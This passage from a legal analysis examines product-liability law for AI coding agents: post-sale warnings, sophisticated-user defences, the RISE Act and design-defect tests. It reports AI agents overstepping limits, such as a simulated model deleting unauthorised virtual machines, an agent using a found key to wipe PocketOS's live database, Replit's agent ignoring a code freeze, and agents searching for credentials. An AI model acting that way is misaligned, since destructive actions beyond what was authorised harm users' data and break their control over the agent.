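Some updates increase a known risk. OpenAI reported in its card for GPT-5.6 that the new models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. In one simulated case, a user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it chose three others without asking and removed working files there. A customer who had based rules and permissions on GPT-5.5's behaviour had a reason to revisit them, and OpenAI knew this when it released the update.

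An update can also be safer overall but riskier in one respect. Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol in the coding simulation, but more flags for searching for credentials. For a company with spare access tokens in its project files, that increase could matter more than the overall improvement. If the vendor told this company only that Astra was "our safest model yet", the claim would be accurate but would omit the risk the company most needed to know about.

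Under the Restatement, a seller must warn after the sale if a reasonable seller would do so. It lists four conditions for this:

- The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- The seller can identify the users who need the warning and can reasonably assume that they don't know of the risk.
- A warning can reach those users effectively, and they can act on it.
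- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Some states reject or narrow this duty, partly because a manufacturer may have no idea who owns a twenty-year-old machine. That concern hardly applies to an agent vendor, which has an account and usually an email address for each customer, and can put a notice on the screen. When Anthropic decided to make auto mode the default across most of its Claude apps, it said it would email enterprise account administrators first. A court might not need the special rule, because a subscriber receives each new model as part of a continuing service, and the court could treat the update as a new supply that requires its own adequate warning.

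A notice of an update still has to meet the ordinary test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, opens with better coding, faster output and lower prices. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a separate documentation page, tells developers that the model behaves differently from its predecessors and directs them to guidance on approvals and on instructions written for earlier models. That is useful and fairly specific, but only for developers who find it. The page also suggests adding text that urges the model to be persistent if it stops too early or asks for approvals it doesn't need. Before a team gives such an instruction to an agent with production access, the vendor should tell them whether it makes overstepping more likely.

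When the agent vendor and the model developer are different companies, the vendor is usually better placed to send the notice. Anthropic may not know who uses its models through Cursor, but Cursor's maker knows its customers and can see which model each has selected.

The date of the defect matters less for claims under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. A manufacturer normally has a defence if the product was probably not defective when it went on sale, but loses that defence if the defect came from a software update within its control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe.

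## Deciding whether the user's expertise excuses a missing warning

A vendor that warned badly, or not at all, can defeat a warning claim by proving that the user did not need the warning. For example, nobody has to warn a roofer that ladders slip. US tort law has three rules based on this idea. The sophisticated-user defence applies when the expert is the person harmed. The sophisticated-intermediary rule applies when an expert buyer stands between the supplier and the person harmed, and the learned-intermediary rule applies when that expert is a doctor.

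These rules generally do not bar claims about a product's design. Plaintiff Magazine's *Sophisticated users have rights, too* (2012) explains that *Chavez v. Glock*, a California decision about a pistol, confirmed that an expert user can still recover damages for a defective design.

### The sophisticated-user defence

Courts developed the defence from section 388 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an earlier edition of the unofficial summary that judges often follow. Section 388 makes a supplier liable for physical harm if it knows or should know that its product is likely to be dangerous, has no reason to believe that users will realise this, and fails to take reasonable care to tell them. Courts inferred that a supplier need not warn users of a danger if it has good reason to think they already know of it.

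The leading case is the California Supreme Court's *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008). William Johnson, an air-conditioning technician, had completed a year-long course and passed a five-part exam for the highest federal certification in his trade. His work included brazing, or joining pipes with intense heat, on a system that contained the refrigerant R-22. Heated R-22 can break down into phosgene, a poisonous gas that Johnson blamed for scarring in his lungs. He sued the maker of part of the system for failing to warn him. Since 1997 he had received a safety data sheet whenever he bought R-22, and he had sometimes read it. But he said he had not understood that he should avoid heating the refrigerant, and he had never heard of phosgene.

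Johnson lost without a trial. The court held that a manufacturer need not warn a trained user of a danger that the user knew or should have known about. It judged this by what people in the trade generally know, because a manufacturer cannot find out what each technician failed to learn. The evidence showed that technicians had known of the danger since as early as 1931. Federal certification required them to understand it, and even Johnson's expert agreed that they should have known.

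Under California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 1244* (Judicial Council of California, 2023), a manufacturer using this defence must prove that the user knew or should have known of the danger at the time of the injury because of the user's "particular position, training, experience, knowledge, or skill".

States differ on which claims the defence covers. California applies it to both negligence and strict liability, while federal judges in Michigan and New Jersey have confined it to negligence. Mondaq's *The California Supreme Court Adopts the Sophisticated User Doctrine* distinguishes the Restatement test, which concerns what the manufacturer had reason to believe about its users, from the test in *Johnson*, which concerns what the users should have known. Under the Restatement test, an agent vendor's own records could decide the case. If its logs showed thousands of developers letting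 agents read folders full of live tokens, the vendor would struggle to argue that it believed they understood the danger, though it could reply that they knew the risk and accepted it.

### The sophisticated-intermediary rule

Suppliers often never meet the people their products hurt. In *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016), the California Supreme Court considered a claim by William Webb, who handled cement pipe for a building-supply firm between 1969 and 1979. The pipe contained asbestos and had no warning label. In 2011 doctors diagnosed Webb with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. He sued Special Electric, a broker that had supplied the pipe's maker, Johns-Manville, with crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos. Johns-Manville was the largest manufacturer of asbestos products in the country.

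The jury assigned 18 percent of the fault to Special Electric, 49 percent to Johns-Manville and the rest to others. The trial judge then overturned the verdict against Special Electric, reasoning that nobody needed to tell Johns-Manville about asbestos. The Supreme Court held that the judge was wrong to do so. A supplier that relies on an expert buyer must prove two things:

- It warned the buyer adequately, or it knew that the buyer was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger.
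- It actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn the people who would later encounter the product.

Whether a supplier reasonably relied on a buyer to warn others depends on how grave the danger is, how likely the buyer is to pass the warning on, and whether the supplier could have warned people directly. Special Electric had no evidence that it had ever relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone. The evidence also did not show that Johns-Manville knew how much more dangerous crocidolite was than ordinary asbestos, and one of Special Electric's salesmen had called it safer.

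The supplier, a ski-binding maker, won in *Persons v. Salomon* (1990), an earlier case that the court discussed. It had told a rental shop which boots did not work with its bindings and how to treat them. It had no practical way to reach each skier, and the shop had its own duty to warn its customers.

The rule fits a model developer better than an agent vendor. If Anthropic supplies the model inside Cursor, it can argue that Cursor's maker is an expert buyer with its own duty to warn, and that Anthropic cannot put a notice on another company's screen. Anthropic would still have to show that it actually relied on Cursor's maker to warn users, for example with a supply contract that requires safety notices to be passed on. An agent vendor that claims to have relied on a customer's IT department has a harder case to make, because it controls the screen every user sees and could warn them all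 at almost no cost.

Two of the seven justices in *Webb* would have gone further than the majority and required a supplier to warn its direct buyer unless it knows that the buyer is *actually* aware of the danger. Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye, joined by Justice Chin, argued that such a warning is so easy to give that it should be required, and that otherwise each company in a chain could assume that the next one already knows. This argument is even stronger for software, since a vendor can send a warning with every update.

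### The learned-intermediary rule

Courts usually trace the rule about doctors to the Eighth Circuit's *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1966), which the manufacturer lost. A later decision, *Krug v. Sterling Drug*, describes how Sterling sold chloroquine, a malaria drug, as an arthritis treatment, and how the drug could damage patients' eyes. According to another court's summary on vLex, the Eighth Circuit held that a drug maker must make reasonable efforts to warn the medical profession about rare side effects in unusually sensitive patients if it knew or should have known of them. An agent vendor might therefore struggle to persuade a court that a failure was too rare to mention.

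A drug manufacturer owes its warning to the doctor, who decides what to tell the patient. This is because the doctor knows the patient, makes a recommendation, and understands technical information about the drug that the patient cannot easily evaluate.

A case involving a surgical robot tested the limits of this reasoning. In 2008 Dr Scott Bildsten removed Fred Taylor's prostate with a da Vinci robot that belonged to Harrison Medical Center. The maker, Intuitive Surgical, had advised surgeons to choose patients with a body mass index below 30 and no earlier lower abdominal surgery, and to tilt them steeply head-down. Taylor had an index of 39 and three earlier surgeries of that kind, and because of his weight Bildsten did not tilt him steeply. Bildsten had done two supervised operations with the robot, and this was his first without supervision. Taylor suffered a torn rectum and other serious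 complications, and died about four years later.

The jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning the surgeon, Bildsten. But Justice Owens (2017), writing for Washington's Supreme Court in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*, ordered a new trial because the trial court had not instructed the jury that Intuitive also had to warn the hospital. The hospital owned the robot and decided which surgeons could use it, so it needed to know the risks to set its own requirements. Owens compared the hospital to an airline, which needs the aircraft manual as much as its pilots do.

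The decision rests partly on the wording of a Washington statute. Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers' Duty to Warn*, called the decision an unwarranted expansion of the duty. Even the state's hospital association sided with Intuitive, arguing that hospitals are not best placed to decide which procedure a patient should have.

This reasoning suits agents better than the rest of the learned-intermediary rule does. A company's security team decides who may connect an agent to production, much as Harrison decided who could operate the robot. If the vendor warns only the developer using the agent, it gives the security team no reason to restrict access.

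Michelle Himes had 26 sessions of electroconvulsive therapy, which treats severe depression by inducing a seizure, after at least nine drugs had failed to help. She alleged that it caused permanent brain damage and memory loss, and that the device's maker had not told her doctor of those risks. Her doctor said he would have recommended the treatment even if he had known of them. California's Supreme Court held in *Himes v. Somatics* (Groban, 2024) that a patient can still win by proving that her doctor would have told her of a stronger warning and that a prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment, despite the recommendation.

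Groban also explained that the learned-intermediary rule defines whom the manufacturer must warn and is not a defence, so the patient has to prove that the warning to the doctor was inadequate. That is a heavier burden than the claimants in the other two cases faced, so agent vendors have a reason to seek the same treatment. They would have difficulty getting it because a developer who connects an agent to a database does not examine the company's customers, recommend the agent to them or ask for their consent.

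A vendor selling to clinics may have a stronger defence in its contract. In *Sampson v. HeartWise*, the licence for heart-disease software left the clinic with final responsibility for interpreting scans, and the court held that the developer owed no duty of care on that point (Hogan Lovells, *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*). But a doctor who interprets a scan has a chance to catch the software's mistake before acting on it, which isn't the case when an agent deletes a patient's allergy record.

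### How specific the expert's knowledge must be

Almost every developer knows that AI systems make mistakes, but far fewer may have known in April 2026 that an agent doing routine work in a test environment might find a key to another system and use it to delete live data. A vendor will describe the danger broadly and a user will describe it narrowly, and the description chosen can decide whether the user's expertise excuses the missing warning.

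California's cases favour describing the risk fairly specifically. In *Johnson*, the issue was whether the technician should have known of the "particular risk" that injured him. In *Webb*, knowing about asbestos did not establish knowledge of crocidolite. The Judicial Council cites two more decisions in its notes. *Buckner v. Milwaukee Electric Tool* (2013) requires the manufacturer to show that expert users know what it knows about how severe the harm could be and how to avoid it. Under *Scott v. Ford* (2014), speculation about a risk does not establish that a user should have known of it.

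Users may lose even if they didn't know the specific danger. Johnson had never heard of phosgene, but he lost because he should have known that heated refrigerant gives off toxic gas. By the same reasoning, a developer could lose without having foreseen the exact command an agent would send or the file in which it would find a token.

A practical way to choose the description is to ask what precaution the knowledge would have prompted. If knowing only that much would have led a competent user to take a step that would have prevented the loss, a fuller warning would have added little. The table applies this test to what developers could have learned before PocketOS lost its database.

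| What the developer should have known | Where they could have learned it | Precaution it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems make mistakes | General notices in AI products | Check the agent's work |
| An agent may delete things that nobody asked it to delete | News reports about Replit and Kiro | Keep separate backups |
| An agent may break an explicit rule | Reports that Replit's agent ignored a code freeze | Rely on permissions, not instructions |
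| An agent may look for another system's key and use it | Mainly Anthropic's system card for the model | Keep live keys where the agent cannot read them |

Checking the agent's work would not have saved PocketOS, because the deletion took nine seconds. So knowing that AI makes mistakes should not be enough for the defence. Separate backups would have made recovery much easier, and by April 2026 the danger of unrequested deletions was well known. Cursor's maker could therefore reasonably argue the defence for the days of disruption caused by having no recent copy. Its argument would be weaker for the deletion itself, because the precaution that mattered there was moving the token, and there is less evidence that developers generally knew the danger of leaving it where it was.

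The date of the loss also matters, because the *Johnson* test measures knowledge at the time of the injury. A manufacturer can therefore rely on what the trade learned after the sale. PocketOS's loss was widely reported, so a developer who loses a database in the same way in December 2026 will find it harder to claim ignorance than PocketOS would have.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive has no separate sophisticated-user defence. A court considers how much safety a person is entitled to expect, and can take into account the group of users the maker intended the product for. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so an expert's knowledge of the danger would not by itself defeat a claim.

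### The vendor's best argument and the reply

A vendor's lawyer would start by citing news coverage. Since July 2025, developers have repeatedly read about agents that deleted databases, and they discuss such failures on the forums they use for work. Competent developers also limited what each credential could do, kept tested backups and separated test systems from live ones before agents existed, because people and ordinary scripts delete things by accident too. And only the user knows which credentials are on the machine and what they unlock.

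The lawyer could add that unnecessary warnings do harm. The California Supreme Court adopted the defence partly because people who constantly see warnings about familiar dangers learn to ignore all warnings. Anthropic's figures on permission prompts are consistent with that concern.

The user can reply first by pointing to the test results. Johnson and the manufacturer had access to much the same information about the refrigerant's chemistry, but an agent vendor may have incident logs, records of near misses and failure rates under different settings that no customer has seen. Some of this information is public, such as Anthropic's test results for Claude Opus 4.6. But Johnson received a safety data sheet with each purchase of refrigerant, whereas Anthropic publishes its system cards separately from Cursor.

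Updates also make the defence harder for the vendor to use. Phosgene behaved the same way in 2002 as it had in 1931, but an agent can change with each release, as OpenAI's models did with GPT-5.6, and a trade cannot generally know about a change made last week. If a danger is new or worse in the latest version, the vendor has little basis for the defence until news of the danger has spread, unless the vendor publicises it.

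Skill in programming is also different from knowledge of a particular model. Johnson's certification covered the substance that hurt him, but someone can write excellent database software without knowing how an agent responds to an authentication error. Willison's surprise at what Claude Fable 5 did with a browser is a mild example.

The user's control of permissions is the least helpful part of the vendor's argument at this stage because it does not show that the user knew why prevention was necessary. A homeowner who controls the gas tap may still need to be told that the boiler leaks. The user's control does show that the user could have prevented the loss, which is relevant to the user's own carelessness and so to how a court divides the fault.

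On balance, the defence should succeed against an experienced developer when the danger was common to AI agents and an ordinary professional precaution would have prevented the harm, but it should fail when the vendor knew something important about its own agent that developers in general did not. Because a vendor using the defence must prove that users knew, or should have known, about its agent's failures, it has a reason to publicise them.

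### Developers, founders and IT departments

The vendor has the easiest case when the user is a professional developer. Even so, developers have no equivalent of the federal exam in *Johnson*, so the vendor would need other evidence of what developers generally know, such as training courses, professional guidance and testimony from working developers. Someone who has run agents against live systems for a year should know more than a database specialist who installed one yesterday, but the *Johnson* test is objective, so a court may treat them alike if both present themselves as professionals.

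A founder without engineering training is harder to classify. Running a software company is a "position" under California's jury instruction, and customers expect founders to understand their product. But the instruction covers what the founder should have learned about the agent from that position, and selling software may teach very little about credentials. A vendor that advertises an agent to people who cannot code can hardly claim that its users know what professional coders know. Lanphear, a lawyer who writes for companies defending product claims, similarly says of health AI that courts have been sceptical of manufacturers that blame misuse when the product's design invites it.

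The claimant is often the founder's company rather than the founder. Courts usually attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, so a company with three engineers cannot rely on the founder's inexperience alone.

A firm with an IT department that tests tools and controls access looks like a sophisticated buyer, and if the firm itself suffers the loss, the department's knowledge will normally count against it. The result changes if an employee is harmed instead. Suppose the firm gives a sales assistant an AI agent, and the agent deletes the family photographs on her own laptop. According to *Pfeifer v. John Crane* (2013), which the Judicial Council also cites, an employer's expertise does not automatically protect the supplier from employees' claims. The supplier needs a good reason to believe that the employer will protect its employees or that they will learn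 of the danger some other way.

The injured person may be the user's customer, like the patient whose allergy record an agent deleted. She never saw the agent, so only the clinic could have acted on a warning. If the clinic already knew of the danger, the vendor will argue that the missing warning made no difference, and *Johnson* supports that argument. The patient can reply, citing *Webb*, that an intermediary's expertise is not enough, and that the vendor also needed reasonable grounds to rely on the clinic. A vendor has better grounds for relying on a hospital with a security team than on a two-doctor practice that signed up online. If the vendor wins this point, the patient may still have a claim against the clinic, whose knowledge of the danger makes its lack of precautions harder to excuse.

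### The RISE Act

Congress could resolve much of this uncertainty by statute. The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) would give AI developers immunity from civil liability for certain errors when a "learned professional" uses their product to serve a client. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), the bill's sponsor, Senator Cynthia Lummis, names physicians, lawyers, engineers and financial advisers, and stresses that they would still have a duty to verify what the AI produces.

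To qualify, a developer would have to do the following:

- Publish a model card before deployment, covering matters such as testing, limitations and safeguards, and keep it up to date.
- Publish the "model specification", including the system prompt and the guiding documents it uses in training. It could remove trade secrets unrelated to safety if it justified each removal in writing.
- Give professionals clear and conspicuous documentation of known limitations, failure modes and appropriate uses.

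The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, and it would not bar claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation. The definition of a developer includes a company that sells an AI product under its own brand, so an agent vendor could qualify even if it licensed the underlying model.

Most disputes about coding agents would fall outside the bill. Under its terms, a learned professional must hold a licence, certification or other authorisation from a federal or state authority and owe a duty of care to clients. Ordinary software developers need no such licence, so the bill would not have protected Cursor's maker from PocketOS.

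The clinic's case is less clear. The vendor might be immune if a doctor used the agent while treating the patient, but probably not if an office manager used it to tidy the records, because the manager is not a learned professional. The type of failure could also matter. The bill's definition of an error includes an "action" only if it is false, misleading, fabricated, deceptive or incomplete in a foreseeably harmful way, and those words describe bad advice better than an unwanted deletion. The vendor would have a stronger argument under another part of the definition, which covers a product's failure to perform a task that it "expressly or implicitly represents itself as capable of performing".

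For cases within its scope, the bill would make a vendor's immunity depend on disclosure, whereas the sophisticated-user defence excuses a vendor that gave no warning. That would encourage vendors to publish what they know. But the bill would also extend immunity to all civil liability for the error, which appears to include claims about a defective design. A vendor could disclose a dangerous failure, leave out a cheap safeguard and still be immune unless its conduct was reckless. The injured client would then have to recover from the professional, who may have had no way to verify an action that took effect at once.

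The rule on updates is also generous to developers. A developer would have 30 days to revise its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure, and would lose immunity only if its delay caused harm after that deadline. If a new version deleted a client's records on its tenth day, the developer could argue that it was still immune even though its documents described the old version. The client could answer that the developer also had to maintain its disclosures continuously.

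None of this is law. PolicySoup's page on the *RISE Act of 2025* showed the bill still with the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026, and LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2081* listed no companion bill. The RISE Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its current session ends in early January 2027. The effective date in the bill's text, 1 December 2025, has already passed.

Other members of Congress want to move the law in the opposite direction. Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). In October, Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* described the proposal as draft legislation. Senators Durbin and Hawley have introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would define AI systems as products and create a federal liability framework for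 them, though Lanphear thinks it is unlikely to pass. For now, a vendor that wants to rely on its customer's expertise has to prove that expertise under state law.

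## Testing whether the agent's design was defective

A vendor that defeats a claim over its warnings can still be liable for the agent's design. The claimant would argue that the agent should have worked differently, for example by asking before it deleted anything or by keeping a copy. The injured clinic patient can bring this claim. A business can too if a court treats its data as property, although the contract may still cap what it recovers.

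### What a design claim has to prove

US courts use two tests for defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. This test helps a user who told an agent to leave the production database alone, because people expect a tool to follow a clear prohibition. A vendor would answer that ordinary users also expect language models to make mistakes.

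The consumer expectations test works badly when users have no firm expectation. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994, reprinted by Open Casebook), a driver alleged that her Camaro's design let a front wheel break loose in a collision and crush the floor into her ankles. The California Supreme Court held that jurors may not rely on the test when they cannot judge from common experience how safely the product should have performed. If a product has a specialised group of users, experts may testify about what that group expects. Working developers could therefore testify that they expect a coding agent to respect a code freeze. Their expectations would be less useful for deciding whether a harness should recognise an unfamiliar API command as a deletion.

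Most courts rely mainly on the risk-utility test, which weighs a product's dangers against its usefulness and the cost of making it safer. The Restatement (Third), as reproduced in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, treats a design as defective when "a reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided foreseeable risks and its omission leaves the product not reasonably safe. The claimant usually has to propose the alternative and show that it would have prevented or reduced the harm. The proposal must be a specific design change, such as requiring the user's confirmation before the agent runs any command that deletes a storage volume, rather than a general claim that the agent should have been more careful.

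The user's expertise also bears on whether the design was defective, but only as one consideration among several. Chief Judge DiFiore (2019), in *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc.*, lists seven factors that New York juries weigh. Most concern the product, such as its usefulness, the likelihood of injury and the availability of a safer design at a reasonable price. Two concern the claimant: whether careful use would have avoided the injury, and how much awareness of the danger can be attributed to the claimant. Both weigh more heavily against an experienced developer than against a patient who never saw the agent.

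States also differ on who must prove what. A Texas statute requires the claimant to prove that a safer alternative existed and that the defect caused the harm. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant who shows that the design caused the injury can require the manufacturer to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. California's rule helps users of agents, because the vendor holds most of the data on how often its agent fails and what each safeguard costs.

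Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety a person is entitled to expect, and the claimant does not formally have to prove that an alternative design existed. The directive provides that a better product on the market does not by itself make an older one defective, so a vendor's release of a more obedient model in June would not prove that its May model was defective.

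### Why a warning does not replace a safer design

Comment l to section 2 of the Restatement (Third) says that a seller who can reasonably design a risk out of a product should do so rather than leave a significant part of it to a warning, because warnings may not reach users, and users may be inattentive or lack the motivation to comply. In one illustration, a garbage truck has large red letters telling workers to keep their hands and feet away from the compactor. A worker who loses his balance and falls against the blade can still claim that the truck needed a guard, because a warning can't prevent an accidental fall.

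In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), the Texas Supreme Court applied this rule to a user who had disobeyed nearly every instruction he was given. Roberto Martinez was leaning over a 16-inch tyre while fitting it to a 16.5-inch rim when the tyre exploded. A label on the tyre, with a picture of a worker thrown into the air, warned against mounting it on a 16.5-inch rim and against leaning over it while inflating it. Martinez said he had just taken a 16-inch tyre off the same rim and assumed the sizes matched.

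Nobody claimed that the label was inadequate. Martinez's expert proposed a different bead, the steel-wire loop that holds a tyre to its rim. According to the manufacturer's own expert evidence, the existing bead might break at 60 pounds per square inch when the tyre and rim were mismatched, while the alternative would not break until at least 130. Competitors had used the alternative in light truck tyres since 1977. The court upheld the verdict for Martinez by five votes to four, treating the warning as one factor for the jury to weigh, not as a complete defence.

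An agent vendor that displays the warning "review every command before approving it" is in a similar position. The warning counts in its favour, but a jury may still find the design defective if the vendor could cheaply have made the command reversible. The vendor's own data on how rarely people read approval requests would support that finding.

The manufacturer in *Uniroyal* also argued that the stronger bead would only postpone the accident, because a mismatched tyre would later burst on the road. The Texas Supreme Court agreed that an alternative design must not introduce an equal or greater danger, but the company's witnesses could not name anyone hurt that way. Agent vendors may have better evidence that a proposed safeguard would create new dangers. Adding approval requests can make users pay less attention to all of them, and storing extra copies of customer records increases the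 risk of theft.

### Whether disobedience could be a manufacturing defect

A claimant would prefer to allege a manufacturing defect, because that claim needs no alternative design and the vendor cannot defend itself by proving it was careful. Under the Restatement, a product has a manufacturing defect when it "departs from its intended design even though all possible care was exercised". A vendor intends its agent to follow instructions, so when the agent deletes a database it was told to leave alone, the claimant can argue that it has departed from what the vendor intended, much as a soda bottle that explodes in a waitress's hand departs from what the bottler intended.

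The difficult part of this test is deciding what counts as the agent's "design". Courts compare the item that caused the harm with the maker's plan for it, not with how the maker hoped it would perform. Every car company intends its cars to stop, but if every car of one model has weak brakes, the brakes are a design problem. Customers who select the same version of an agent normally get the same model and harness. If that version breaks a rule once in 10,000 risky tasks, every copy has that tendency, including copies that have never broken the rule.

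The claimant's best reply is that a language model's behaviour comes from training and nobody plans it line by line, so the nearest thing to a plan may be the vendor's written description of how the agent should behave. Herbosch makes a related proposal, to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. If courts accepted the written description as the "intended design", however, the vendor would be strictly liable for every harmful departure from it, however rare and however good the safeguards. Some people would welcome that result, but it would hold agents to a stricter standard than courts apply to other complex products, so a claimant should not rely on this argument alone.

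The category fits better when a fault makes a particular customer's service differ from what the vendor planned. In 2025 Anthropic reported that infrastructure faults had degraded some of Claude's responses, and that one misconfigured group of servers had inserted stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Other customers using the same model at the same time were unaffected. If a fault like that caused an agent to misread a file path and delete the wrong folder, it would closely resemble a cracked latch.

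A third route does not require the claimant to choose a category of defect. Under Section 3 of the Restatement, a jury may infer a defect from the accident itself if accidents of that kind ordinarily result from a defect and other causes do not fully explain this one. Ramakrishnan's proposed negligence rule borrows from this malfunction doctrine. A vendor would resist the inference by pointing to other causes, especially a broad token or an ambiguous prompt, which gives the claimant another reason to preserve the transcript.

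### Comparing the alternative designs

| Alternative design | Who can build it | What it can stop | Costs and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation before irreversible actions | Agent vendor; infrastructure provider | Commands that the software recognises as irreversible, if the user reads the request | Interruptions; inattentive approval; deletions hidden inside scripts |
| Delayed deletion | Infrastructure provider | Permanent loss of a deleted volume, if somebody notices in time | Storage; scripts that expect immediate deletion |
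| Narrowly scoped credentials | Infrastructure provider offers them; user selects them | Any action outside the token's purpose | More setup; tasks that fail because the scope is too narrow |
| Separate test and live systems | Platform or user | Errors in test work that would otherwise reach customers | A second system to run; no protection if a live key is within reach |
| Rollback | Agent vendor for files; infrastructure provider for databases | Permanent loss of whatever the snapshot includes | Storage; work done since the last snapshot; sent emails and payments |

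The second column shows which alternatives a claimant can use against each defendant. Replit supplied both the agent and the platform, so a customer could fault it for omitting any of the five. Cursor's maker did not run PocketOS's storage, so it could not have delayed the deletion. A claim against it has to be based on an alternative that the harness could have implemented.

One possible safeguard is to require confirmation before the agent deletes anything on another company's servers. The harness would have to recognise the command, which is easy for a standard delete command, but a request to a hosting company's API can take any form the host chooses. The vendor could require confirmation for a broader category, such as every command that sends a credential to an outside service, but this would interrupt a lot of harmless work. Another safeguard is to keep the agent from reading files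 that contain keys unless the user allows it. That would have stopped the PocketOS deletion before the agent had a token to misuse, but agents often need keys for legitimate work, such as running tests against a payment service.

Narrow credentials are the most reliable of the five when their scope restricts the right thing. A token that could only add and remove web domains could not have deleted a volume, whatever the agent tried. A token restricted only by environment might not have helped PocketOS, so the claimant's expert should describe the proposed token by the operations it permits.

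The developer who lost 48,000 files would probably have approved the script if asked to confirm it, because it looked like the job he had requested. A snapshot of the affected folders would have let him restore the files, provided it included the folders that the junctions pointed to. The rewind feature that Anthropic added to Claude Code in 2025 restored files changed with the agent's editing tools, but not files that a shell command had deleted. A claimant would therefore have to show that extending rollback to this kind of loss was practical.

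A safer model is also an alternative design. In Anthropic's published tests, models differ widely in how often they take destructive actions. The claimant must still prove that the safer model, or the training method behind it, was available when the vendor supplied the version that failed. For an agent sold by subscription, the date of supply is probably the day the version in use was released, not the day the customer signed up.

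### A worked risk-utility example

Suppose an agent asks a user to confirm 60 irreversible actions a year. Each confirmation takes ten seconds, and the user's time is worth $60 an hour. The confirmations take ten minutes a year and cost $10.

Suppose also that the agent might cause a $100,000 loss, and that confirmations cut the yearly chance of this by 0.1 percentage points if the user reads them. The expected saving is 0.001 × $100,000, or $100 a year. The safeguard is then worth ten times what it costs, and a vendor that left it out would have trouble calling its design reasonable.

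That assumes users stop every bad action they are asked about. If they approve 90 percent of bad actions unread, the saving falls to $10 and the safeguard only breaks even. These dollar figures are illustrative, but Anthropic has measured the share of dangerous commands that paid testers stopped in an experiment. The table uses those results.

| Share of bad actions that users stop | Yearly saving | Yearly cost |
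|---|---|---|
| All | $100 | $10 |
| 17% (early in a session) | $17 | $10 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | $13.60 | $10 |
| 10% | $10 | $10 |
| 5% (after 50 or more prompts) | $5 | $10 |

A claimant who proposes more confirmations could thus lose on the vendor's own data, and would be wiser to propose fewer. If the agent asked only before the five most serious actions of the year, the cost would fall to about 83 cents. If users then stopped half of the bad ones, the saving would be $50. Nobody has shown that users would stop half, so the claimant would want the proposed prompt tested on real users.

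Delayed deletion can protect data even if nobody is paying attention when the command runs. Holding a deleted 100-gigabyte volume for 48 hours costs about $1 if storage costs 15 cents per gigabyte a month. Somebody still has to notice the loss within two days, but a company whose customers cannot find their bookings will notice, as PocketOS did almost at once. The delay would not protect data erased from a volume that itself remains in place, as happened to the Railway customer whose database command wiped the volume's contents.

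The least reliable number in any such calculation is the yearly chance of the loss. If confirmations reduce that chance by one in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000, they save $1 even if the user reads every one carefully, and the $10 safeguard looks wasteful. Published test rates do not give this figure, but the vendor's incident records might, so those records are the most valuable documents in a design case.

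Vendors can also object that a confirmation may take much longer than ten seconds. An agent that stops at midnight for confirmation may do nothing until morning, and the customer bought it to work unattended. Texas courts accept that a manufacturer need not destroy a product's usefulness to make it safe. This is a strong objection to a prompt before every command, but a much weaker one to a delay or a snapshot, which let the agent keep working.

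### Earlier accidents and later repairs as evidence

After PocketOS lost its database, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API. After Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's data, the company's chief executive announced automatic separation of development and production databases, along with a planning mode in which the agent could not change anything. US evidence law limits the use of such changes as evidence that the earlier design was defective, because companies might otherwise hesitate to fix a danger for fear that the fix would be used against them in court.

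Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence* sets out Rule 407, which bars evidence of measures taken after an injury when it is offered to prove negligence, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. A court may admit the evidence for another purpose, such as impeaching a witness or proving that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes that. A well-advised vendor will therefore concede that it could have built the safeguard and argue only that leaving it out was reasonable.

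The rule covers only changes made after the harm in the lawsuit, according to a 1997 committee note in Justia's *Rule 407*. Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion before PocketOS lost anything, so PocketOS could cite this to show that a delay was practical. Similarly, a Replit customer who lost data in 2026 could cite the changes that Replit announced in 2025. Many federal courts also hold that the rule does not exclude evidence of repairs made by someone other than the defendant, so a claimant suing one vendor could point to safeguards that a competitor adopted.

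State rules on evidence of later design changes vary. In *Uniroyal*, the tyre company had switched some of its tyres to the stronger bead a year after making the tyre that injured Martinez. The jury heard about the change because the Texas rule did not then apply to strict liability. *Rule 407 Texas Rules of Evidence* now bars such evidence to prove a product defect, but it allows a manufacturer's written notice of a defect to a purchaser as proof of that defect. An email telling customers that "a bug allowed the agent to skip approval for some deletions" might qualify, but an announcement of a new safety feature probably would not. California's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's equivalent rule does not apply to strict liability claims.

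Courts more readily admit evidence of earlier accidents. The jury in *Uniroyal* heard about 34 other lawsuits over mismatched tyres, although 33 involved tyres without the picture warning, because the accidents only had to be reasonably similar. A claimant could use that reasoning to introduce evidence of other deletions by the same agent. The vendor would reply that a different model, harness or permission setting made those deletions too dissimilar.

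### Safety features that an informed buyer declined

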